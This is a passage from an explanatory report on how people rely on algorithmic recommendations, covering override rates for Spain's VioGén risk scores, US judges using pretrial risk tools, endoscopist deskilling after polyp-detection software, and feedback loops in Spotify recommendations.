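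The override rate can also change because the mix of cases changes. The share of active cases rated "not appreciated" fell from 68% in 2015 to 45% in 2021, according to Eticas's own figures, although Eticas describes the distribution of risk levels as stable. Suppose that officers always change 2% of scores at that level and 8% at every other level, and that scores follow the same distribution as active cases. The overall override rate would then rise from 3.9% to 5.3% over those six years, even though officers treated each kind of case the same way throughout.

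### What a 95% acceptance rate can hide

Suppose a police force receives 1,000 scores, 100 of which are wrong, and officers change 50. The acceptance rate is 95%. If every change either corrects a wrong score or makes a correct one wrong, that rate is consistent with all of the following outcomes.

| Which 50 scores officers change | Errors caught | Correct scores spoiled | Wrong levels at the end |
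|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ones | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| A random selection | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Only correct ones | 0 | 50 | 150 |

If the officers accepted every score, 100 would be wrong. The officers in the first row halve that number, but in the other two rows the women would be safer if the officers changed nothing. A force with perfect judgement would change only the 100 wrong scores, so its acceptance rate would be 90%, just five points lower than that of each force in the table.

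Even the first row does not show how much thought the officers gave the other 950 cases. They may have studied every file and missed 50 subtle errors, or they may have looked properly at only half the files, caught every error in those, and signed the rest unread. To tell the difference, a supervisor would have to know how many of the missed errors an attentive officer could have spotted, the same difficulty as with the housing official's forged payslips.

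*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could override a risk tool when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They appeared to draw on relevant information that the tool lacked, and they reacted less to recent dramatic events. A court would therefore gain from more overrides only if they were made by judges like these.

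The same analysis is harder to do in Spain, because the score can change the outcome it predicts. If the software rates a woman's risk as high, officers patrol her street and the man stays away, the score may have been right but look like a false alarm. González Álvarez and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they test the form's predictions against later violence. Randomly withholding protection from some women to check the scores would be unethical.

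A single rate from one period also doesn't show whether officers have come to agree with the system more often. A rate of 95% might follow 80% five years earlier, or 99%, or it might have been 95% every year since the system began. The ministry is well placed to track the rate over time, because VioGén asks officers for their reasons whenever they disagree. If officers changed 5% of all 7.1 million assessments, the ministry's records would hold some 355,000 dated disagreements.

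### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

Researchers have followed American judges over time. In Kentucky, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial and whether to require money bail. The state's pretrial officers had been producing risk scores for years, but judges were free to ignore them until a 2011 law required judges to consider them. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the law also made release without money bail the default, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it.

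*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) uses records of more than a million criminal cases to compare decisions before and after the law. As soon as it took effect, judges set bail terms that required no money for many more defendants. The share of defendants who went free before trial rose only slightly, partly because many of those now released without payment would otherwise have paid and gone home. More defendants also missed court dates or committed new offences while free.

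Over the next few years, judges gradually returned to their earlier practice and the effects wore off, even though judges saw the scores repeatedly and the law required them to consider the scores. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis of growing deference predicts.

Several explanations would fit. Judges hear about it when someone they released commits a serious crime, and such vivid feedback makes people lose trust in a system. They hear much less about people they detained who would have caused no trouble. They may also have learned that they could depart from the default by giving a short, standard reason that nobody would question. And they had years of practice deciding bail before the law made a score mandatory, whereas a newly trained officer in Spain has only ever worked with VioGén.

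The study's evidence is strongest for the first months. A sudden change on the date of a new law is hard to attribute to anything else, but a slow decline over several years could have many causes, including Kentucky's switch to a different risk tool in 2013. Judges who return to old habits may also not be returning to independent judgement. A judge who sets the usual bail amount for a charge, as he did in 2010, may be thinking as little about the defendant as one who approves whatever the risk tool recommends.

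Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that under the same law, judges were more likely to override the default of release for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Some of the gap arose because judges responded to the law differently across counties, with those in whiter counties becoming more lenient. But a gap also appeared among defendants with moderate scores who came before the same judge. Stevenson also found that regional differences mattered, and once she accounted for them, she saw no effect of the tool on racial disparities in detention.

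Albright's finding complicates any plan to protect human agency by encouraging overrides. The judges were using their own discretion, and when the tool recommended releasing a Black defendant, that discretion made it more likely that he would have to pay bail to go home.

### Virginia's second opinion

Virginia introduced risk scores at a later stage, sentencing. One tool identified people convicted of nonviolent offences whose risk was low enough for a punishment other than prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges took the scores into account but often departed from the recommendations. Judges were especially lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as high-risk because of their age.

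Overall, the tool did not detectably reduce imprisonment or reoffending. If a judge regards youth as a reason for mercy and the algorithm counts it toward a higher risk score, the judge's departures from the algorithm might be errors. They might equally reflect a moral view about the purpose of sentencing, which a prediction of reoffending cannot settle.

Virginia used a second tool for sexual offences. It allowed judges to exceed the normal sentencing range for people with high scores, but sentences for rape fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score worked as a second opinion and made judges more comfortable being lenient, because they could point to the score if the defendant later reoffended.

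This influence differs from the automation bias in Skitka's experiments. The score changed the consequences the Virginia judge would face if she was wrong, but it may not have changed her estimate of the danger, and she may have wanted to be lenient all along.

### When disagreement has a price

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as both information and a default that carries a penalty for departing from it. Most accounts of risk scores assume that a score changes a decision by changing what the decision-maker believes. The penalty may be institutional, for example if overrides attract audits, or psychological, since people tend to feel a loss more keenly when they have moved away from a reference point themselves.

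A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. An officer decides between ordinary and extra protection for a woman. Extra protection that turns out to be unnecessary costs 1 unit. Leaving a woman without it when her partner attacks her again costs 9. If the officer believes that the probability of a new attack is p, extra protection is worthwhile when the expected harm of doing without it exceeds the expected waste:

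9p > 1 − p, which gives p > 10%

Now suppose that the software recommends ordinary protection and that overriding it costs the officer 1 unit in paperwork and exposure to blame. She will order extra protection only if

9p > (1 − p) + 1, which gives p > 20%

An officer who believes the risk is 15% would order patrols if she were working alone. With the software, she does not order them, although she still believes the risk is 15%, so she is relying on the recommendation without deferring to it.

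If the software recommends extra protection, the same penalty discourages the officer from removing it. She would remove it only if 1 − p were greater than 9p + 1, which is impossible for any probability p. So she never lowers a score, even when she is certain that the woman is safe. A force of such officers would appear to have a rule against downgrades even if it had none.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that people respond too strongly to recommendations when departing from them has a downside of this kind. One remedy they consider is for the algorithm to withhold its recommendation in some cases, so that the person has no default to depart from and decides on her own beliefs. Spain could not easily adopt this, because every woman needs a risk level and each level triggers a set of compulsory measures. But it could ask officers to record their own assessment of the risk before the software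 displays a level.

The model is consistent with what is known about VioGén, but that evidence supports it only weakly. Officers who disagree with a score have to give reasons. After the 2020 judgment, they also knew that lowering a score before a killing could lead to a court case, while an officer who had kept the software's level could cite its assessment to justify the decision. This pressure could produce an acceptance rate of 95%, but so could accurate scores or officers accepting scores without reading them.

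The ministry could distinguish between these explanations by dropping the requirement to give reasons in some provinces and checking whether overrides increased there. The housing office could run a similar test by abolishing its override form.

Kentucky comes closer to such a test, because the 2011 law changed the status of the scores more than the information in them. Judges could consult the scores before the law, but afterwards each score came with a default decision, and judges had to explain departures from it. Their decisions changed immediately. The model predicts that jump. An account based only on beliefs would need a reason why judges learned so much from scores that were already available, though part of the reason could be that many had never looked at them.

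In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Albright compared cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. She found that a recommendation to be lenient itself affected borderline decisions. In her interpretation, the recommendation reduced the harm to judges' reputations when a release ended badly. This agrees with what Stevenson and Doleac suggest about Virginia. It also adds to the default model, because it shows that a recommendation can make agreeing easier as well as make disagreeing harder.

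The later years in Kentucky are harder to reconcile with the model, because a constant burden of departing from the default should have a constant effect, and the effect faded. Either the burden fell, perhaps because judges learned how little the duty to give reasons required of them, or the fear of releasing a dangerous person came to outweigh it. Either way, a default that nobody enforces appears to lose influence. In Spain the default comes with compulsory measures and a log of who changed what, so there is less reason to expect it to weaken.

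### Screeners who noticed wrong scores

Child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania provide a rare view of how people respond to incorrect scores. In Allegheny County, hotline staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect should be investigated. From 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the authorities would later remove the child from home. A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong.

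De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores the screeners saw and the decisions they made. The tool had changed the screeners' decisions in general, so they were not ignoring it, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This held even for the highest scores, where screeners needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

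The fault created an unplanned test of how screeners respond to errors. Experimenters who plant errors usually tell participants to expect them, or make them obvious to anyone who checks. The screeners were doing their normal work and had real families to consider. Their behaviour is good evidence that people do not automatically stop using their judgement when a screen shows a recommendation backed by an institutional barrier.

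Why it stayed active is less certain, because the study did not vary the screeners' working conditions. One plausible explanation is that the screeners had listened to the caller, while the tool calculated its score from administrative records such as earlier contact with welfare services. If a caller described a child in immediate danger and the score was 3, the conflict gave the screener a reason to look again.

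A VioGén officer has talked to the person concerned and usually knows far more about the case than the form can record. But the software computes the score from the officer's own answers. If she has underestimated the danger, her answers will probably reflect that, and the low score will seem to confirm her view. She may take it for a second opinion when most of it is her own opinion, weighted by the software. She gets a warning only when the weighting produces a score she did not expect.

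The screeners' experience may also have helped. Many had been making these decisions before the tool arrived and knew what a serious report sounded like. This would fit Bainbridge's worry that the first generation of operators relies on skills that the next will never acquire. The study covers the tool's early period and did not follow screeners long enough to show whether they kept catching errors, so it cannot settle the question. The screeners followed correctly calculated scores more often than faulty ones, which shows that they could detect a malfunction. But even a correctly calculated score is only an estimate, so this does not prove that they made the right decision for each child.

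More recently, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial in an American court in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* Chance determined whether the judge received a pretrial risk assessment in each case. The cases without one show what the judge decides unaided, a baseline that police and court records normally lack. Access to the assessment did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate.

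The judge in that trial evidently contributed something the score lacked. The result conflicts with Angelova and colleagues' estimate that most judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, though the two studies examined different courts and tools and measured accuracy differently. A trial of this kind could also answer the question about growth that the Spanish figure does not resolve, if the court kept withholding the assessment from a random share of cases for several years.

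## Computer-aided polyp detection in colonoscopy

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that looks for polyps during a colonoscopy. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others over the following months, so doctors still examined some patients unaided. Researchers compared those unaided examinations with ones from before the software arrived. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth had fallen by about a fifth. A larger Norwegian trial, which tested doctors after they had stopped using similar software, found no significant change.

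### What the software marks and what clinics measure

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a screen. She looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer, and removes those she finds. The camera produces 25 to 30 images per second, and a polyp may be recognisable in only a few of them. Detection software analyses the images as they arrive and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. Each box is a recommendation to look more closely, and she decides whether to follow it. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it will not mark a polyp behind a fold that she never looks behind.

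Endoscopists do not know at the end of an examination what they missed, so clinics track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination or to die of it.

The software seems to raise the adenoma detection rate while it is on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. The American Gastroenterological Association still made no recommendation on its use, because the evidence that it prevents cancers or deaths is very uncertain. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to a medical journal, argues that a high detection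 rate probably protects patients because it reflects careful inspection, but software can raise the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas without making anyone inspect more carefully. This objection is weaker for examinations done without the software, which are the ones that matter for deskilling.

### The decline in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI assistance in roughly the three months before and the three months after detection software was introduced. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before the introduction (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of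 finding one after the introduction were 0.69 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

If the two groups of patients were alike, about six in every hundred had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found if they had done the examination a few months earlier. Nobody could identify those six patients, so it would be hard to record any of these examinations as an incident.

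But the patients in the two periods may have differed. Once the clinics had the software, the date of the examination determined whether it was used, but patients were not randomly assigned to come in autumn or winter. Anything else that changed between the two periods could therefore have lowered detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists case mix, season and longer-term trends as other possible explanations.

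Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic examinations. The total number of these examinations, with and without the software, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients who had waited longer may have had less worrying symptoms, or different ones.

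The differences that Budzyń and colleagues could measure do not explain the fall in detection. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger patients, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by almost 30 percentage points to lower the detection rate by six points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59. The second period also included more men, which should have raised the rate slightly because men have more adenomas.

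The missing data are a bigger problem. The reason for the examination is unknown for 37% of patients, and there are no data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope. Endoscopists in busier clinics may have hurried this inspection. Zhou considers the missing times important and thinks some differences between the patient groups probably remain despite the adjustment. She also finds it unclear whether all the unassisted patients in the second period were randomly assigned to that group.

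Another reason for caution is that endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software, which is below their own unassisted rate a few months earlier. If the software had raised detection by about a fifth, as in the pooled trials, and nothing else had changed, the rate would have been around 34%. Detection would fall both with and without the software if patients had fewer adenomas, if examinations were hurried, or if endoscopists had become worse at exposing the bowel lining to the camera.

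Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, suggesting that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit because using it had made the endoscopists worse in the unassisted examinations used for comparison. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had used such software.

Detection rates fell at all four clinics, and fell most at the two that had started with the highest rates. A clinic with an unusually high rate in autumn would tend to return to its normal rate in winter. This may explain why rates fell further at some clinics than at others, but not why they fell at all four. Endoscopists still found about six advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, per hundred examinations. Any additional adenomas they missed may therefore have been mostly the less dangerous kind,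 although the numbers are too small to be sure.

### No significant change in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori, an endoscopy researcher in Oslo, also took part in the Polish study.

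| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, each with over 2,000 earlier colonoscopies | 6 with over 1,000 and 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
| Unassisted colonoscopies | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Timing of the second unassisted period | While endoscopists also used the software on other days | After endoscopists had stopped using it |
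| Detection by experienced endoscopists | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The Norwegian odds ratio in the table is for the six experienced endoscopists. Three of them found fewer polyps afterwards and three found more. The ratio compares each endoscopist's own results over time but does not adjust for changes in their patients. In the last phase, 8.0% of these endoscopists' patients were having a check-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, down from 11.4%. Such patients have polyps about twice as often as people examined because of symptoms, so this change may account for much of the small drop in polyp detection.

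The two 95% intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. A fall in the detection rate from 28% to between 23% and 26% would give an odds ratio in that range and so fit both studies. A rough comparison of the two ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference between the countries could be due to chance. The Norwegian trial makes a large and lasting decline less likely, but it does not refute the Polish finding.

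It was also better at detecting a large decline than a small one. Pedersen and colleagues report an 87% chance of detecting a five-point change, but that figure is correct only for all 13 endoscopists combined. For the six experienced ones, a simple calculation that treats every examination as independent gives nearly a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall like the one in Poland, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a three-point fall.

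The Norwegian measure could also have hidden a decline, because it left out polyps that the endoscopists judged by eye to be smaller than 5 mm. The software helps most with small adenomas. In a trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, endoscopists found adenomas of 5 mm or less in 33.7% of patients with the software and 26.5% without it. If endoscopists come to depend on the software, they would probably first miss more of these small adenomas. Both results could then be correct, because endoscopists could be missing more small adenomas but no more large ones.

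Timing is another possible explanation. The Polish endoscopists switched between assisted and unassisted days, whereas the experienced Norwegians performed their last set of examinations an average of about four months after the assisted ones. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a decline may occur while people are using the software and disappear after they stop.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), counts against this explanation. It followed a hospital for three years while half of its examination rooms had the software. Detection in unassisted examinations did not decline. Endoscopists who started with detection rates of at least 25% improved, and the others stayed about the same.

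Over three years, though, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single hospital and that developers of the software were on the research team. The editorial also mistakenly describes the Polish decline as strongest among less experienced endoscopists. All 19 endoscopists in the Polish study were veterans, so inexperience cannot explain why the two studies' results differ.

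### Lost skill, less attention or different patients

The Polish figures could have fallen because the endoscopists lost skill, paid less attention, or saw patients with fewer adenomas. Lost skill seems unlikely because the change appeared so quickly. The 734 assisted examinations in the study average about 39 per endoscopist, plus some among the first 100 at each clinic, which Budzyń and colleagues excluded. It would be surprising if so few examinations undid a skill that doctors had built up over 28 years, since the airline pilots in the simulator study had kept their hand-eye skills well. The experienced Norwegians averaged 181 assisted examinations each and showed no significant loss afterwards.

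Attention can change much faster. An endoscopist who has got used to the software's boxes may search less actively on a day without them, even though she knows the software is off. Budzyń and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that reliance leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without the software. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less across colonoscopy videos when the software was on, and another in which people examining mammograms found less when they expected computer support. The eye-tracking experiment doesn't show whether the habit persists after the software is taken away.

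The software's benefit can vary within a day. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* reports that endoscopists in Montreal using the software found adenomas in 49.9% of patients during the first three procedures of the day and in 39.9% later on. Without it, they found adenomas in about 40% throughout the day. The drop may have occurred because endoscopists tired of the boxes, since skill does not change within hours.

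Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study. On this view, an endoscopist who can rely on the software's boxes spends less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole lining or judging which growths matter. That would be a form of delegation, perhaps a sensible one. Van de Sande and colleagues say the Polish results show this shift is already happening, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure where anyone's effort went. If the endoscopists had exposed more of the lining, they should have found more adenomas with the software than they had previously found without it, but they found fewer.

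Radiology provides the closest thing to a test of whether such a decline reverses. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* describes three senior radiologists who had used AI for about 26 months to find small growths in the lungs. After stopping, they reread 980 chest scans that they had first read before they used AI. They had originally reported a growth in 37.8% of the scans. They reported one in 26.5% just after stopping and in 43.2% after three months without AI.

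The radiologists read the same scans each time, so differences between patients cannot explain the drop. But nobody established which growths were real, so the radiologists may have become more cautious rather than less observant. The original readings were also part of normal hospital work, while the later ones were for a study. The recovery does not show whether they had lost skill or attention, because they were also practicing during the three months without AI.

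To separate the three explanations, a trial could randomly assign some clinics to get the software now and others to get it a year later. The waiting clinics would have the same seasons and the same national screening policy, so neither could explain a decline seen only at the clinics with the software. Endoscopists at all the clinics would also examine the same recorded colonoscopies, with known polyps, before the software arrived and again some months later, which would rule out different patients as an explanation.

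The researchers could track the endoscopists' eyes to distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of attention. An endoscopist who never looks at a polyp has probably stopped searching properly, whereas one who looks straight at it and moves on may no longer recognise it. The researchers could also tell a random half of the endoscopists, just before the second test, that a colleague would check every recording. If those endoscopists immediately returned to their old level, they had not lost the skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works both with and without the software, in a random order.

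### Whether trainees learn to search

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "never-skilling" for failing to develop an ability because AI does the mental work through which people would normally acquire it. Unlike a veteran who loses a skill she once had, a trainee who has always seen detection boxes might learn to wait for them and never learn to search a bowel systematically.

In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry particularly about sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas and can also lead to cancer. They say the software does little to help find these lesions, so a trainee who relies on it may learn to overlook them. The Polish study did not count them in its detection rate. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that any decline might be larger if these lesions were included, because spotting them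 takes more mental effort, but say this still needs testing.

The seven less experienced Norwegian endoscopists found polyps in 31.9% of patients before the software was introduced, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Most of the apparent lasting gain arose because three of those with low detection rates performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio for detection after the software compared with before it was 1.03, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.34. The software helped these endoscopists while they used it, but their unaided detection did not clearly improve or worsen afterwards.

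That is only partly reassuring. The last examinations took place an average of 17 months after the first, and doctors at this stage might be expected to improve in that time. If they would have improved without the software, not improving was a loss. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so some of these doctors may have had little left to gain. Only a comparison group that never used the software could settle this, and the trial had none. All seven doctors had also performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so they had learned the basics unaided.

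Most research on trainees tests whether the software helps them while they are using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomised trials that compare assisted with standard examinations. These trials can show that beginners find more adenomas with the software, but not how well they would do without it after training with it for a year. To find that out, a training programme would have to randomly assign beginners to learn with or without the software and then test them all unaided.

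### Regular practice without the software

Both letters recommend regular work with the software switched off. Levartovsky and Kopylov want such sessions for trainees, along with formal tests of competence. Van de Sande and colleagues propose them for practising doctors too, either in routine work or in simulation. They also want hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI, which would at least reveal a decline that might go unnoticed when assisted results are good.

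There is little evidence that regular unassisted work prevents deskilling. Mori told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now." The Polish clinics had in effect already tried it, since endoscopists did 648 of the 1,382 examinations in the second period (47%) without the software. If the decline was real, doing almost half of the examinations unaided did not prevent it. The Japanese hospital also mixed assisted and unassisted work and saw no decline, but nobody there compared endoscopists who regularly worked unassisted with others who never did. The radiologists did better after three months without AI, but that is a much longer break than an occasional unassisted session.

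Ordinary unassisted examinations may not train an endoscopist very well, because she never finds out which polyps she missed. She could learn more from recorded examinations in which experts have already identified the polyps, or from reviewing recordings of her own unassisted examinations with the software on.

Unassisted sessions with real patients could also lead to missed adenomas. If the software raises detection by eight percentage points, as in the pooled trials, switching it off for one examination in ten would mean that about eight fewer patients per 1,000 have an adenoma found. The reduction may be smaller in everyday practice. At Zhou's hospital, a three-month trial found no significant difference in detection with and without the software, and the endoscopy unit stopped using it.

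## Recommendation feeds for music, video and shopping

Over-reliance on a music app is hard to measure. Polyp-detection software is right or wrong about each growth it marks, but a song recommendation has no correct answer, and a listener who accepts every suggestion may simply like the songs. The songs she plays also help determine what the app recommends next, whereas an officer who accepts a VioGén score doesn't change the weights behind the next score. A slight tilt toward one kind of music could therefore grow without anyone deciding that it should.

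### The feedback loop

Spotify had more than 50 million songs in 2019, more than anyone could look through. A recommender system makes such a catalogue usable by scoring each item by how much a particular user is likely to enjoy it, then sorting the items by score. The user picks something near the top of the list. The service adds her pick to the data it uses to estimate her preferences, and the next list reflects it.

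A user picks from the items the system shows her, in the order it ranks them, so her pick does not show what she would have chosen from the whole catalogue. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) uses the term "algorithmic confounding" for what happens when a service learns from its users' behaviour without accounting for its own influence on that behaviour.

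In a hypothetical example, a listener who likes jazz and folk equally happens to play 52 jazz songs and 48 folk songs in her first week on an app. Each week after that, the app shows her the two genres in the proportions she played the week before. If a song's position on the screen did not affect her choices, jazz would stay at 52% on average, so the loop by itself preserves an initial imbalance but does not increase it.

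People tend to click on items near the top of a list, though, and this app puts the leading genre first. Say that its better position makes her 1.2 times as likely to pick any given jazz song as any given folk song. The odds of jazz to folk, which start at 52 ÷ 48 = 1.083, then grow by 20% a week:

odds after n weeks = 1.083 × 1.2ⁿ

After ten weeks the odds are about 6.7 to 1, so 87% of what she plays is jazz, even though she still likes the two genres equally.

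Now let exposure change her taste as well. Define her taste for jazz as the share of jazz she would pick from equal numbers of jazz and folk songs in random order. It starts at 50% and moves each week a tenth of the way towards the share she has just played. Her taste also affects what she picks:

new odds = last week's odds × 1.2 × (taste for jazz ÷ taste for folk)

| Week | Jazz played if taste is fixed | Jazz played if taste changes | Changing taste for jazz |
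|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 81% | 58% |
| 10 | 87% | 99% | 73% |
| 20 | 98% | over 99% | 91% |

By week 10, the app's records would look like a jazz fan's whether or not her taste had changed. To find out which was true, the app could show her equal numbers of tracks from both genres in random order for a while. If her taste had stayed the same, jazz would immediately return to half of what she played, but if it had changed, jazz would make up 73%.

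Some evidence suggests that recommendations change people's tastes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems* reports research on music in which recommendations shaped consumers' preferences as well as reflecting them. But exposure can also make people tired of something. PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* describes a simulation in which the system showed a good item so often that the user got sick of it. The system never learned that a break would have restored the user's enjoyment. A jazz listener in the same position would drift away from jazz, and the app might misclassify her as someone who had never liked it much.

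### Simulated users who grow more alike

Chaney and colleagues simulated the feedback loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items became available each round, and each user consumed one item. Users based their choice on how much they expected to enjoy an item and how high it ranked on the list. They compared four common recommendation methods with a random list and an ideal list, which ranked items by how much each user would actually enjoy them.

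Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number that at least one of them had. If two listeners have each played 50 songs and have 20 in common, their overlap is 20 ÷ 80 = 25%. The researchers calculated this overlap for each user and the user the system rated as most similar, then compared it with the same pair's overlap under ideal recommendations.

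When the systems were trained only once, overlap between users rose slightly for a while and then returned to the ideal level. When the systems were retrained after every round, overlap rose above the ideal level and kept rising, without a matching gain in enjoyment. This happened with all four methods. Users who enjoyed their items less relative to the ideal generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour.

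The difference between training once and training repeatedly most clearly shows that small effects can build up in such a system. None of it came from persuasion, since the users' tastes were fixed. But the users also had unusually limited choice. They consumed exactly one item per round and could choose only from the system's recommendations and the newest items, which the simulation mixed into every list. Even under those conditions, the effect may not be inevitable. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the training data to correct for the system's influence, which increased enjoyment and reduced overlap.

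Real listeners seem to have moved in the opposite direction. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who adopted Spotify listened to a larger set of music, which makes any two people more likely to have songs in common. After adjusting for this, adopters' listening became less alike. The effect grew over time and was stronger for heavy users, so repeated use may well have made people's listening more individual. Spotify also gives people a search box and a vast catalogue, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of recommendations.

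### Listening diversity on Spotify

People can become less alike while each listens to a narrower range of music, for example if one drifts to jazz and another to folk. Two studies of Spotify in 2019 measured the range of each person's listening, but only one can support a causal claim.

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) used the listening histories of more than 100 million people to measure how diverse their listening was. It mapped songs so that those often found in the same playlists were close together, and counted a person's listening as less diverse the more tightly their songs clustered. It compared songs that users had found themselves, through searches or their own collections, with "programmed" listening, such as radio stations and personalised playlists. For the vast majority of users, the programmed listening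 was less diverse. Users whose listening became more diverse over a year also moved away from programmed listening and towards their own libraries.

This is only a correlation. A listener might use the radio when she wants more of the same and the search box when she wants something new, so radio listening could be less diverse even if the radio didn't cause the difference. Anderson and colleagues offer this explanation themselves. They also ran a randomised experiment on 540,000 users, but it compared ways of ordering songs in playlists and counted streams and skips, so it does not show how recommendations affect diversity.

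Users' scores for listening diversity in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with their scores a month later and 0.56 a year later. This suggests that diversity is partly a lasting trait, but it doesn't rule out gradual narrowing, since the correlations would be just as high if everyone's listening narrowed at the same rate.

The study that can support a causal claim is *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), a field experiment on podcasts. For two weeks, 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there could see a shelf of ten podcasts. Each subscriber was randomly assigned either a personalised selection, based mainly on the music they had played, or the podcasts most popular with people of the same gender, age group and country. Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%, mostly because more people tried a podcast.

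Holtz and colleagues measured the diversity of each person's listening with Shannon entropy, where s is the share of streams in each podcast category:

diversity = −Σ s × ln(s)

Someone who listens to a single category scores 0. An even split between two categories gives 0.69, and a nine-to-one split gives 0.33.

Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average diversity was 11.5% lower with the personalised shelf than with the popular one. Holtz and colleagues do not treat that comparison as causal, because personalisation also changed who streamed. Some people played a single comedy podcast only because the personalised shelf offered it. Their diversity score of 0 lowers that group's average, while similar people who saw the popular shelf played nothing and so are left out of the comparison.

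To get around this, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast whichever shelf they saw. Personalisation lowered the diversity of what they streamed by 0.07, about a tenth of the difference between streaming one category and splitting streams evenly between two. This estimate is causal only under the strong assumption that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between these people and those who would have streamed a podcast only if they saw the personalised shelf.

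The experiment also tested only one round of the feedback loop. Spotify chose the podcasts from data it had already collected, did not update them, and hid the shelf from anyone who had played or followed a podcast. The recommendations narrowed people's listening, but the experiment can't show whether years of updated recommendations would narrow it further.

After the experiment, the differences between the groups quickly shrank, and some disappeared. The same would happen to the listener with a fixed taste in the example if her app stopped favouring jazz. But Spotify first removed the shelf, then gave everyone the personalised version in late May, so the two groups were soon seeing the same thing again. Two weeks may also have been too short to change anyone's taste.

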